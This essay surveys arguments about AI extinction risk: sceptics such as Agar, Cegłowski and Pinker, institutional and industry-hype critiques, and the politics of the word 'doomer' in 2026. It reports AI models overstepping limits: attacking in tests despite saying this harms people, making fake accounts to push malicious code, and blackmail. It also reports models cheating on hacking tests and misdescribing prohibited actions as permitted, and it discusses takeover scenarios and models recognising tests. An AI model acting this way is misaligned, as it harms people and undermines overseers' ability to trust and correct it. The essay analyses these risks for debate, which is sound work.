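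The critics still have a good point about timing. Everyone agreed that a superintelligence would eventually understand people, but its developers have to shape its goals before then. Fairly weak systems turned out to understand a lot, whereas earlier writers expected developers to have no usable account of human values at that stage. Developers can therefore describe what they want in ordinary language and use one model to judge another's conduct. This improves on the situation Bostrom described, though it doesn't make a system care about what it understands.

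Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. AISI also found that every frontier model it tested tried to cheat in hacking tests. When asked about it, the models called their behaviour wrong in fewer than half of cases, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. They often described prohibited actions as permitted, so their understanding may not be quite as good as a friendly conversation suggests.

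MIRI can fairly say that it warned about this gap between knowing and doing. But the gap isn't evidence of an underlying alien goal. People also do things they know are wrong when they badly want to finish a job, and the same models act on their understanding most of the time. People who hold the moderate-risk view see the gap as a fault that developers may be able to shrink, with help from the model's own understanding. Sceptics argue more broadly that writers whose most famous examples look so unlike real AI deserve less trust on their other claims.

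More capable models could still settle some of this. If they kept to people's intentions even when that meant failing a task, and even when they believed nobody was watching, the distinction between understanding what people want and adopting it as a goal would be a much weaker reason to expect catastrophe. The sceptics would have to give up their most natural reply if models instead became better at explaining what people want and worse at acting on it.

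## The sceptics, from the first reviews to Pinker and Alexander in 2026

People doubt that AI will end humanity for several reasons. Early critics of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* often said that superintelligent machines were too far off to matter, or that engineers would learn to control them along the way. In 2026 the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that the fear rests on a confused idea of intelligence. Others expect slow-moving institutions to hold AI back, or accuse the AI industry of inventing the story of extinction. Progress over the past ten years has most weakened the argument that superintelligence is far away, and has barely affected some of the others.

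### The first reviews of Superintelligence

Brundage, who reviewed the book for the journal *Futures* in 2015, was sympathetic. He thought Bostrom had refuted the "null hypothesis" that nobody needs to take the future risks of AI seriously today. He was less impressed by the book's advice. Bostrom wants society to hold back dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, but gives little guidance on which are which. He also wants rival AI projects to collaborate, but doesn't explain how to get competing companies to do so. Nobody has solved that problem since, and the pressure to compete was one of Coxon's main complaints in 2026.

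Brundage also cites Katja Grace's doubt about the crossover, the point at which an AI does most of the work of improving itself. Grace had looked for evidence that technologies improve faster when people spend more on them, and found surprisingly little. If extra effort produces little extra progress, an AI that works on improving itself may not improve much. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are now improving almost twice as fast, mostly because of help from AI. This is evidence against Grace's doubt, but it covers only one company over a short period.

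The philosopher Nicholas Agar was more dismissive. In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence* (2016), he agreed that nobody knew how to control a superintelligence, but denied that this was a reason to slow down. Agar thinks controlling AI is like improving batteries, because the progress that creates the problem will also supply the solution. Nobody has any idea how to fetch a live Tyrannosaurus from the Cretaceous, so it would be odd to start building cages for one. Nobody in 2016 could build a battery that would take an electric car 600 kilometres either, but everyone knew roughly where the solution would come from, so city planners could sensibly assume it would arrive.

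Agar accuses Bostrom of conflating two claims. The first is that we could do little to stop a superintelligence that decided to wipe us out. The second is that progress in AI is likely to produce a superintelligence that decides to do this. Much of *Superintelligence* consists of thought experiments in which Bostrom imagines how a machine could defeat our attempts to control it. Agar points out that these support only the first claim, while only the second gives us a reason for delay. He adds that if resistance were as hopeless as Bostrom suggests, delay wouldn't be enough and we would have to abandon AI altogether, a conclusion MIRI later came close to drawing.

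His own optimism rests on the idea that agency, the ability to make plans and carry them out, comes in degrees. IBM's Watson, which beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, could name Christchurch as New Zealand's second-largest city but couldn't plan a trip there. Agar expected the first artificial agents to be similarly clumsy, so that people would notice when one had bad goals. If a computer that was supposed to study the causes of cancer decided to give people cancer instead, it would have to explain why it had started to recommend tobacco and sunbeds. Its makers could correct it as parents correct a child, and could also rewrite its code. He expected that as the machines became more skilful, they would keep one another in check.

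Some of this has held up well. Claude Mythos 5, which made fake accounts to push malicious code during a test in 2026, was a clumsy agent in Agar's sense. It could form a harmful plan, but it got caught, and Anthropic's next models overstepped far less often in tests. The part about rewriting code has not held up, since developers now train their systems instead of writing them.

The comparison with batteries also makes the problem look easier than it is. Anyone can tell whether batteries are improving by measuring how far a car goes on a single charge. An AI that does better in safety tests may have become safer, or just better at recognising tests. Ten years after Agar wrote, Hubinger was still waiting for a plan.

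Agar compares the risk from AI to the risk of going for a jog, which slightly raises your chance of a heart attack that morning but is worth it for most healthy people. The comparison works only if the risk from AI is also very small, which the two sides dispute. A jogger also risks only their own life, and has agreed to do so.

### Cats, emus and a poll of experts

Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, made a humorous early attack in a talk in Zagreb, *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (2016). He began with the physicists who wondered in 1945 whether an atomic bomb might set the atmosphere on fire. Their calculations showed a satisfactory margin of safety, and they could trust the result because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well.

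He then reduced Bostrom's argument to six premises:

1. Thinking minds exist.
2. The brain is an ordinary, if very complicated, arrangement of matter.
3. Many kinds of mind are possible, including some much smarter than ours.
4. Computers can still become much smaller and faster.
5. A machine mind would work at the speed of electronics.
6. Whatever its goals, it would want to improve itself.

Cegłowski calls these assumptions modest, and most readers will accept at least the first four. But they include no claim that the machine's goals would conflict with ours, only that they might be strange. As a summary of Bostrom's argument, the list therefore omits the step that is hardest to defend.

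Cegłowski often used jokes to make his objections. He pointed out that Stephen Hawking was far more intelligent than a cat but could not have made one get into a carrier, and that the Australian army lost a war against emus in the 1930s. These are good reminders that intelligence doesn't automatically bring control, although vets get cats into carriers every day and people control the size of the emu population.

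Cegłowski's more serious objection was that the successful AI systems of 2016 came from feeding enormous amounts of data into fairly simple networks, and that such a network has no part it could tweak to make itself smarter. That is still largely true, but a system can speed up AI research without editing itself. It can write code and run experiments for the people who train its successor, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's models now do.

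According to MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), Cegłowski was bothered less by these technical points than by the near-term misuse of AI, and his main concern was that worrying about distant dangers may distract from it. He also thought that the worry looked bad from the outside, because a small group of clever people believed that the world might end soon and that they were the ones who could save it. Many groups had believed this before, he thought, and all of them had been wrong.

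A belief's resemblance to past mistakes is a good reason to start out doubtful and to ask for strong evidence before changing your life, but it can't settle whether the belief is true. The physicists of 1945 also had a fear that sounded like a prophecy. They checked it with a calculation, but nobody knows how to do the equivalent calculation for AI.

In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, reported in *MIT Technology Review* that he had polled 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence on when we would achieve superintelligence, as Bostrom defines it. Eighty of them answered. None chose the next ten years, and only 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years. Another 67.5% said it would take more than 25 years, and 25% said it would never happen. The article's headline was that experts don't consider superintelligent AI a threat to humanity.

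Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell pointed out in the same magazine a few weeks later that the poll had not asked the fellows that. Russell, one of the best-known people worried about the risk, was a fellow himself and had answered "more than 25 years". Bostrom had not claimed that superintelligence was close either, and Brundage had already complained about newspaper articles that tried to debunk the book by listing things AI couldn't do yet. If it takes decades to learn how to make such a system safe, the work has to begin decades before the system exists.

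The fellows' forecast may still be right. "More than 25 years" from 2016 means after 2041, which is compatible with the AI Impacts survey of 2023. But the forecast is now a much weaker reason for calm, and anyone who said in 2016 that it was too early to worry needs a different argument today. Even 2041 is only 15 years away, and some forecasters expect a much earlier date.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about AI, still objects mainly to the predicted date of extinction. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) tells viewers alarmed by Coxon's television interviews not to worry about extinction by 2030. He agrees that AI is already causing harm, and defends Coxon against personal attacks and false stories about his career. He may well be right about 2030, but most moderate estimates cover a longer period, so his objection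 does not refute them.

### Pinker, Alexander and whether intelligence is one quantity

Pinker criticised people who fear superintelligence in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. In 2022 he took part in a long email debate about whether language models would keep improving as developers made them larger. Aaronson (2022), in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, recalls that Pinker, Marcus and others were more impressed by the blunders of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, while Aaronson and Scott Alexander were more impressed by its abilities.

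On 20 September 2026 Alexander, annoyed by some of Pinker's social media posts, challenged him to a public debate with money at stake. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He wrote that formal debates are a spectator sport that rewards zingers and depends on who is in the audience, and that people should bet on checkable predictions. His suggestion about betting is sensible but hard to apply here, because nobody could collect on a bet about extinction, and the Forecasting Research Institute's participants found few earlier events worth betting on.

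Pinker also stood by his claim that most of the scenarios are "preposterous", starting with the AI that turns our bodies into paperclips. The first of his arguments, which Alexander quotes in full, is that these scenarios treat intelligence as a quantity of power, on a scale that runs from animals through dull and smart humans to AI, and finally to a superintelligence with "perfect omniscience". Pinker says that any intelligent system is instead a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it needs knowledge of the world, which it can get only by observing and experimenting.

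Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that his case needs nothing so grand. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the models will overtake people. He adds that Pinker has been predicting otherwise for years. In 2022 Marcus noticed that models couldn't say how many trophies were on a table if you put down two and then added one. Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. The next model, GPT-4, could do the sum easily, and in 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

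In 2023 Pinker remarked that AI couldn't work out that someone who was alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and doubted that it would "improve exponentially". It is fair to hold these remarks against him. His theory of intelligence is wrong in some way, because it keeps leading him to expect AI progress to stop, and it hasn't.

A sequence can rise for ever without passing a given point, as 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on never reach 1. Alexander anticipates this objection. He agrees that progress will level off eventually, but says nobody has given a good reason why it should do so just below human ability. That seems right, particularly since AI has already passed people at many tasks without slowing down as it neared their level.

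Alexander also defends the idea that intelligence is general. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call *g*, which Pinker himself has written about. Researchers have found similar patterns in rats and across primate species. In AI, the models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without specific training in those skills.

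The evidence from AI that minds have a single faculty called intelligence is weaker than it looks. Each generation of models has had more data, more computing power and more training of nearly every kind, so its skills would rise together even if they were largely unrelated. For a forecast, however, the reason matters little. If developers keep adding all of these things, the next model will probably be better at most tasks, whether or not it has such a faculty.

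Pinker's stronger point is that learning about the world takes observation as well as thought, and comparing one GPT model with the next doesn't answer it. A system can prove a theorem by reasoning alone, but it has to wait for results from patients to learn whether a drug works. MIRI accepts that experiments take time and replies only that fast thinkers would need fewer of them. If Pinker is right about how much observation matters, a machine in a data centre couldn't develop new weapons over a weekend by reasoning alone, and people would have more chances to notice what it was doing.

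This makes a sudden takeover less likely, but it is a much weaker objection to a slow one, in which AI systems learn as everyone else does, by reading what people have written and trying things out. Nobody's argument requires a machine that knows everything, and humans took control of the planet while knowing very little.

Another way to doubt that more intelligence would bring more power is to grant that intelligence is a quantity but argue that it has diminishing returns. In *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, Hanania published an earlier exchange with Pinker that began from an article along those lines. If going from clever to brilliant helps a general less than going from stupid to clever, a superintelligence's advantage over us might be smaller than its test scores suggest. Whether returns diminish this way is an open question, and the answer probably differs between tasks. At noughts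 and crosses, extra skill doesn't help once both players are competent, because they always draw, but a slightly better chess program repeatedly beats a slightly worse one.

### The will to power, elementary blunders and the odds

Pinker has long argued that people who fear AI imagine it as a dominant male. In *Enlightenment Now* he defined intelligence as the ability to find means to a goal, and pointed out that having it doesn't imply any particular goal, such as ruling the world. Animals like us crave power because evolution made us compete, he argued, and nobody has to build that craving into a machine. In November 2026 he was still asking whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power, on a podcast episode that Shermer (2026) describes in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*.

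Pinker starts from almost exactly Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that intelligence can go with nearly any goal. He infers that an AI has no reason to want power, while Bostrom infers that it has no reason to want what we want, and that power would be useful to it whatever it wanted. A commenter on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* recalls Russell putting this argument to Pinker in a podcast debate and inviting him to publish his reasons for not worrying in a journal, where others could test them.

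Russell's reply answers Pinker's version of the complaint well, because an AI can seek access or money just to finish a task, without any craving. The sceptic can still make a narrower claim, that most AI systems will have small goals that can be completed, and that such goals give a machine no reason to take over a country. The usual replies don't refute this. Whether the claim holds depends on what companies build, and they are now trying to build agents that pursue larger goals for longer.

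*Enlightenment Now* also made fun of the idea that an AI could be brilliant enough to rewire our brains yet foolish enough to misunderstand a simple instruction. Bostrom had answered this objection four years before Pinker raised it, describing a machine that understands what its makers want but doesn't care.

Pinker also made a better objection, which gets much less attention. He argued that the stories assume people who are clever enough to build such a machine but stupid enough to give it control of the world without testing it. Engineers do normally test things, and companies test AI a great deal. But the incidents of summer 2026 cast doubt on how careful those companies are, and the attacks by Mythos 5 happened during testing. People can also lose control of a system through a series of reasonable steps, without ever deciding to give it control.

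Pinker's long November essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), discusses the scenarios themselves. It opens with one of the endings of *AI 2027*, a forecast Alexander co-wrote in April 2025. In that ending, a superintelligence gives people cures for most diseases, ends poverty, and waits until its makers believe they have solved alignment. It then decides that humans are in the way and kills nearly all of them with biological weapons.

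Pinker remarks that 2027 was only about six weeks off. This is a little unfair, since the forecasters thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI to arrive, and the passage he quotes puts the killing in mid-2030. As he acknowledges, their median dates were later still.

Showing that one of these stories is far-fetched does little to weaken the claim that a misaligned superintelligence would find some way to win. Any detailed story is less likely than the general claim it illustrates, just as you are less likely to lose your keys in a taxi on Friday than to lose them somewhere this year. But the claim would be suspicious if nobody could describe any plausible way for a superintelligence to win, which is why people keep writing the stories.

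Pinker replied that the probabilities are "moods with decimal points". Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in the novelist's voice, quotes the phrase and awards him the point. The phrase describes well how people arrive at these numbers, but it applies to low numbers as well as high ones. Calling a scenario preposterous is also a judgment of how likely it is, and Pinker has no more data about superintelligence than Alexander does.

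Both men spent a good deal of their letters on manners. Alexander accused Pinker of spreading personal attacks on people who worry about AI, and called his public writing on the subject dishonourable. Pinker denied insulting anyone and apologised for any accidental offence. But Robbins observes that both consider AI dangerous and want governments to regulate it, and that neither wants a ban. The exchange was therefore between a sceptic and a moderate. Alexander doesn't hold the near-certainty view and never had to defend it, so the exchange gives even a reader who thinks Pinker lost no reason to agree with MIRI.

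### Institutions that change slowly

Another kind of sceptic can accept nearly everything Alexander says about the models. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they think people and organisations will set the pace of its effects, because a hospital or a ministry takes years to change how it works, however clever its software is.

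The history of the electric motor gives this some support. As Kapoor and Narayanan point out in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the motor took decades to make factories much more productive, because owners first had to rebuild the factories around it and reorganise the work.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this will lead to superintelligence. They see a growing gap between tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as proofs, and open-ended ones, where it can't. OpenAI's researchers have complained about their agents' judgment, which is consistent with this view. Taking over the world would be an extremely open-ended task, so if the gap persists, AI could be superhuman at mathematics for a long time without being much of a threat as a strategist.

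The obvious reply is that a dangerous system might do harm before hospitals and ministries adopt it, so slow adoption might not protect people from it. AI companies use their own models long before most of the economy does, and Sable, the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, escapes from inside one of these companies. The incidents of 2026 also began in research and testing, not with customers who had adopted AI too eagerly.

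If institutions take decades to absorb a technology, they will probably be slow to regulate it too. Kapoor and his co-authors respond that we should reform institutions now and make society more resilient. They consider resilience the most neglected defence. Better software security or faster detection of new diseases would help against a moderately capable rogue AI, and also against human criminals, but would do little against the kind of superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. How reassuring you find resilience therefore depends on how soon you expect AI to reach that level, and Kapoor and his co-authors doubt most of all that it will happen soon.

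### The charge that the industry invented the story

The science writer Philip Ball thinks that arguing about numbers already concedes too much. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he says that the AI industry has imposed the story of extinction on everyone else. In his account, technology companies have cultivated a myth of super-smart men whose inventions are beyond the rest of us, which implies that the inventions must be terribly dangerous. The companies also present technical progress as a law of nature. After years of this, journalists who hear an employee predict the end of humanity assume that the employee must know.

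AI companies took up the story of AI doom and made it famous, but they can't have invented it. Ball himself mentions that the philosopher Bostrom and the physicist Hawking, neither of whom was part of the AI industry, were giving the same warnings years ago. Wiener and Good had warned about intelligent machines in the 1960s, long before there was an AI industry to speak of.

Other critics suspect a commercial motive. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) lists three versions of the charge. AI companies might be advertising, since an AI powerful enough to kill everyone would also seem capable of routine office work. They might be trying to distract people from harms such as plagiarism. Or they might want regulations so strict that only a few large firms with political connections could comply.

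His first reply is that experts outside the companies worry too. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation, over half put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of control at 10% or more, and 72% wanted safety research to get higher priority. This is strong evidence that the worry isn't only a sales pitch, though academics see the same news coverage as everyone else, and some hope to work for the companies.

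Alexander also points out that the companies' leaders were saying these things before their companies existed. Altman, for example, wrote in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was founded, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. This is good evidence that such people are sincere, and it refutes the cruder charges. But it doesn't refute Ball's claim that the industry now seems to believe its own myth, since a sincere belief can also be convenient, and people rarely examine convenient beliefs closely.

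Finally, Alexander thinks that such a plot would be remarkably stupid, since telling the public that your product may kill them is a poor way to avoid trouble. Some of the companies' fiercest critics have noticed this. Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, flatly denies that AI will exterminate anyone, but thinks the idea may help the movement against large technology companies.

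Parts of the industry seem to agree that the warnings are bad for business. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, reports that industry insiders and political groups are promoting the claim that AI safety is a "psyop" run on behalf of big companies. He says people who want AI left unregulated are using the charge of industry hype for their own purposes. Since he grants that well-funded groups are also spreading the warnings, we can infer very little from the funding about who is right.

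A more literary version of the charge is that technology executives imagine a machine that devours everything in pursuit of a single goal because their own companies behave that way. *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), a post on Alexander's earlier blog, Slate Star Codex, answers with a parody in which Einstein imagined stars that suck up everything around them because star physicists help science departments suck up money that should go to the humanities. You can find a resemblance of this kind for any belief, including true ones such as the existence of black holes.

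The part of Ball's case that holds up is his point about expertise, which the linguist Emily Bender also makes. Knowing how to train a language model doesn't make someone an authority on war, politics or how societies respond to danger, and a forecast of extinction depends on all of these. Coxon and Hubinger are good witnesses to what happens inside their companies and to how far alignment research has got. But their guesses about whether humanity would fail to stop a dangerous AI in time deserve more scrutiny than television interviewers have given them.

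## The dispute over the word "doomer"

After Coxon resigned in September 2026, opponents of AI regulation constantly called people who warned about AI "doomers", which takes less time than examining a forecast of extinction. Many of those people dislike the word, partly because it is usually an insult and partly because it has no agreed meaning.

### From peak oil to AI

In the 2000s, members of internet forums about peak oil used "doomer" for people who expected society to collapse when oil ran short. Some called themselves doomers, including Paul Chefurka, a Canadian whose website encouraged readers to modify their homes for the apocalypse and consider not having children. But Chris Lisle, a US Army Ranger who wrote survival advice for fellow doomers, told them to "adopt a positive attitude".

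The word took on a different meaning in 2018 on 4chan, an anonymous message board, where users drew caricatures of groups they wanted to mock and gave them names that rhymed with "boomer", short for baby boomer. The Doomer was a man in his twenties with a dark beanie and a cigarette who had "simply stopped trying".

Arguments about climate change then made the word more widely known. In 2019 the novelist Jonathan Franzen argued in *The New Yorker* that people could no longer avert a climate catastrophe, and commentators discussed whether this made him a doomer. The climate scientist Michael Mann attacked a paper that made a similar argument for its "doomist framing", which he thought would lead to the same inaction as denying climate change.

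Mann, who thinks climate change is extremely serious, complained that doomers had given up. People who use the word as an insult in arguments about AI usually complain that doomers exaggerate the danger and want governments to do far too much about it. Yudkowsky's 2022 "death with dignity" announcement came close to the defeatism Mann criticized, but MIRI has since called for a treaty.

"Doomer" spread to discussions of AI around 2022 and was common by 2023. It sounds almost the same as "boomer", and "OK boomer" was by then a stock way for younger people to dismiss an older person's opinion without answering it. Some people have since added "foomer", from "foom", slang for a sudden intelligence explosion. The release of GPT-4 in 2023 also made "p(doom)" widely known, although the programmer Tim Tyler had apparently used it in an online comment in 2009.

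### The case against the word

A critic of the word argued in 2023 that it turns a belief into an identity. If someone says that extinction seems likely on the evidence they have seen, you can argue about the evidence. Calling them a doomer shifts the discussion to what kind of person they are, which makes their argument easier to dismiss. The critic drew on an essay by the programmer and investor Paul Graham, who thinks people can't argue fruitfully about anything that has become part of their identity. It is also harder for people to change their minds when doing so means leaving their friends' side.

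That pressure doesn't depend on the word, though. The same critic admitted showing surprise when people gave an unexpected p(doom), which makes them a little less likely to give an honest number next time. Another forum user blamed social media for making the debate tribal and thought changing the vocabulary would make no difference. That is probably right about Twitter, but people can still choose their words more carefully in an article or a conversation.

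The word's ambiguity is a more serious problem. When the critic asked a few people at a party what a doomer was, their answers differed. The word could mean someone with a p(doom) of about 80% or more; anyone who thinks AI is a big problem worth worrying about, even with a p(doom) of 5%; or a member of the circle of researchers around MIRI, such as Yudkowsky, Soares and Hubinger.

These definitions pick out very different groups. With a p(doom) threshold of 5%, at least half of the AI researchers in the 2023 survey were doomers, while a threshold of 80% would include at most 15% of the safety leaders who answered the February 2026 summit's survey. Hubinger, who says "over 10%", would be a doomer by the second and third definitions but presumably not by the first. Hinton, who says "over 50%", would be one only by the second, unless he means well over 50%.

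Others use "doomer" for someone who has a high p(doom), expects a takeoff so fast that AI has little effect on the world before it becomes dangerous, and believes advanced systems will behave as highly rational agents. Christiano doesn't expect such a fast takeoff, although he gives a 46% chance that humanity will irreversibly mess up its future. People occasionally call someone a doomer for expecting AI to put artists out of work, or for thinking that AI is doomed to remain weak.

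### Who accepts it

Hardly anyone in AI safety seems to want to be called a "doomer". In TechTarget's *Beyond AI doomerism*, Spencer Kaplan, a Yale anthropologist who studies the AI safety scene around San Francisco, says he has never heard anyone in it use the word for themselves. According to the article, though, people do sometimes describe themselves as doomers, and some on Twitter have adopted the word in reply to an insult.

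"Doomer" is sometimes used without hostility. By 2023, people at Open Philanthropy and other organisations in the same circles were using it among themselves as a convenient name for a cluster of views, though they may have applied it to colleagues more often than to themselves.

Brian Green, who directs technology ethics at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, calls the word "doomer" "basically a group signifier". He associates it with effective accelerationists, or e/accs, who want people to build AI as fast as possible. An accelerationist who calls someone a doomer signals their own side in the debate and the side they think that person is on.

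Kaplan says that accelerationists would welcome fast progress even if AI wiped out humanity, because intelligence itself would advance. Someone with this view could have a p(doom) of 90%, yet few people would call them a doomer. The label therefore depends on both how likely someone thinks the outcome is and whether they object to it.

Gary Marcus rejects the label, though he is a doomer by the broadest definition from the party. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he writes that he is "fully with the doomers in wanting to prepare for the future", but he thinks they misjudge the present. He wants society to work much harder on AI safety and says that even 10 to 20 years would not be a lot of time.

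### The case for keeping it

The best defence of the word is that people need a short name for the movement. Its members spend tens of millions of dollars a year advocating a major political programme, so other people are bound to talk about them.

"AI safety" is the obvious alternative, but it covers a lot of work unrelated to extinction. Yudkowsky complained that it had come to mean fundable short-term topics, and promoted "AI notkilleveryoneism" instead, which never caught on. One defender of "doomer" therefore felt forced to choose between an inaccurate term and a rude one, and chose the rude one, but offered to switch as soon as the people concerned agreed on another name.

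This is a good argument for having a name, but it doesn't show that one name fits all these people. Ben Landau-Taylor's *Palladium Magazine* essay *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* illustrates the problem. He writes that the only policy "AI Doomers" mostly agree on is slowing AI down to "buy time", which he describes as waiting for more capable institutions. Readers on the LessWrong forum objected that most people who want more time want it for alignment research. Others said that many policy groups don't aim for a slowdown, and work on transparency rules or preparations for international agreements that would be useful however fast AI develops.

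Landau-Taylor also has a criticism that doesn't depend on the label. He expects that if activists persuade the US government that AI will decide humanity's future, it will develop AI for military purposes rather than stop it. Marcus similarly complains that talk of imminent AGI has made the AI companies far more powerful than they deserve to be. Both may be right that the warnings have backfired, but that wouldn't make the warnings false, and the people who gave them had different aims.

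### The substitutes

Since 2023 people have proposed several replacements, in addition to Rob Bensinger's scale from "fractionalist" to "AGI-grim".

| Name | Whom it was for | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| AI pessimist | people who think a bad outcome is quite likely | also fits critics who reject talk of extinction |
| AI concerned | people who think a bad outcome is likely enough to worry about | doesn't say what the concern is |
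| MIRI-style pessimist | people who share MIRI's whole set of beliefs | means little to anyone who hasn't heard of MIRI |
| AI prepper | people who want to prepare for the danger | suggests someone with a bunker |
| AI strategist | people who want a plan to reduce the risk | could be a management consultant |

"AI pessimist" is the least bad of these terms, but it would include Emily Bender and the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, who are very pessimistic about AI and scathing about predictions of doom. The term also fails to separate how likely someone thinks a disaster is from whether they think people can prevent it.

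A public exchange between Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio illustrates the second problem. LeCun called on AI scientists to speak up if they didn't believe in extinction scenarios, or if they believed "we have agency" in making AI safe. News reports cast him as the optimist and Bengio as the pessimist. But Bengio had replied that "we do have agency", and complained that people were investing 50 to 100 times more in making AI capable than in making it safe. He thought people could reduce the danger if they tried harder, which is a fairly optimistic view.

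"Optimist" is no clearer than "doomer". It could describe someone who thinks superintelligence would kill everyone but is optimistic that governments will agree to ban it, or someone who would be happy for AI to replace us. "AI risk sceptic" is better because it names the claim that the person doubts.

According to a forum post titled *Stop talking about p(doom)*, the substitutes failed because a pithy insult will "handily win the memetic war" against a more complicated phrase. The post advises dropping the jargon and telling the public, much as Coxon later did, that companies are gambling with people's lives on an unproven technology. The substitutes also came from the movement itself, and its opponents had no reason to give up a word that worked for them. The 2023 critic thought a longer phrase might be better because its inconvenience would discourage people from talking about one another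 instead of the arguments.

### "Doomer narratives" in Washington

The word entered US national politics after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. The model disappointed many people who had expected a big step towards AGI. David Sacks, then the Trump administration's AI czar, said, "The Doomer narratives were wrong." Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, wrote that the notion of imminent AGI had been harmful and was "now effectively proven wrong".

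That December, *MIT Technology Review* published interviews with some of the people Sacks had in mind. According to the introduction, which Obsolete reprinted, most of them now expected dangerous systems slightly later than they had a year before. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs Palisade Research, said, "Thank God we have more time". But the interviewees hadn't changed their minds about the danger. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said that even if AGI might be 30 years away, a lot of people should be working on the problem. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of *AI 2027*, called Sacks's and Krishnan's posts "deranged and/or dishonest".

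The interviewees drew the more sensible conclusion from GPT-5. One disappointing model is evidence about how fast AI is improving, so it was reasonable for them to move their dates back a little, but it is hardly any evidence about whether people could control a superintelligence. It wasn't very good evidence about speed either, given how quickly OpenAI's agents improved in 2026.

By the spring of 2026 the dispute involved a lot of money. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that super PACs, American campaign groups that can spend without limit, were accusing "doomers" of holding back American progress and promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. The super PACs' backers included Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with President Trump. Sacks, who had left the White House and started his own super PAC, blamed a "Doomer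 Industrial Complex" for the public's poor opinion of AI.

Safety groups were paying to spread their message. ControlAI, a British non-profit, paid for a collaboration with a YouTube creator that got 1.6 million views, about 200 times as many as its own channel received in 2025 and 2026. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, had funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. A fellowship in Berkeley required its creators to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society, which could include jobs as well as extinction.

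Sponsorship doesn't make a video's content false, and sponsored creators don't always agree with their sponsors. Hank Green, whose science channel ran a sponsored episode, said he still leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us. But competition for views rewards exaggeration. The YouTuber Drew Spartz's video about Anthropic's blackmail experiment flopped at first. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views.

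After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief of global affairs, blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers". A Substack account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It is fair to ask whether particular writers encourage violence, but "doomers" is a poor way to identify them because the word's broadest definition includes Altman himself, who signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

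Sacks said in 2025 that the doomers were wrong, but in September 2026 he described the panic over AI as a political ploy. He suggested that Coxon's resignation had been "orchestrated", according to Hallas (2026) in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*. Trump called fears of AI taking over the world "a HOAX", and Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, described the president's attacks as a "war on AI doomers".

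To find out who was behind the backlash, Johnston collected over 10,000 tweets and sorted them into nine lines of attack. One was that effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much AI safety work, is a "doomer cult". All nine spiked right after Coxon resigned. Many of the loudest accounts had ties to the White House, the AI industry or its super PACs, but some frequent posters had no known ties, and a few were on the left.

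This is good evidence that people with an interest in avoiding regulation amplified the attacks. It can't show how much of the hostility they caused, because Johnston searched specifically for accounts promoting the narrative. Johnston also runs the Midas Project, an advocacy group, so isn't a neutral observer.

### The statement against Anthropic

The name of a political camp should at least predict who sides with whom, and "doomer" failed to do so in a recent case. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement that mixed the supposed camps almost completely.

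*The MisAnthropic Statement* says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". It accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and urges people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power".

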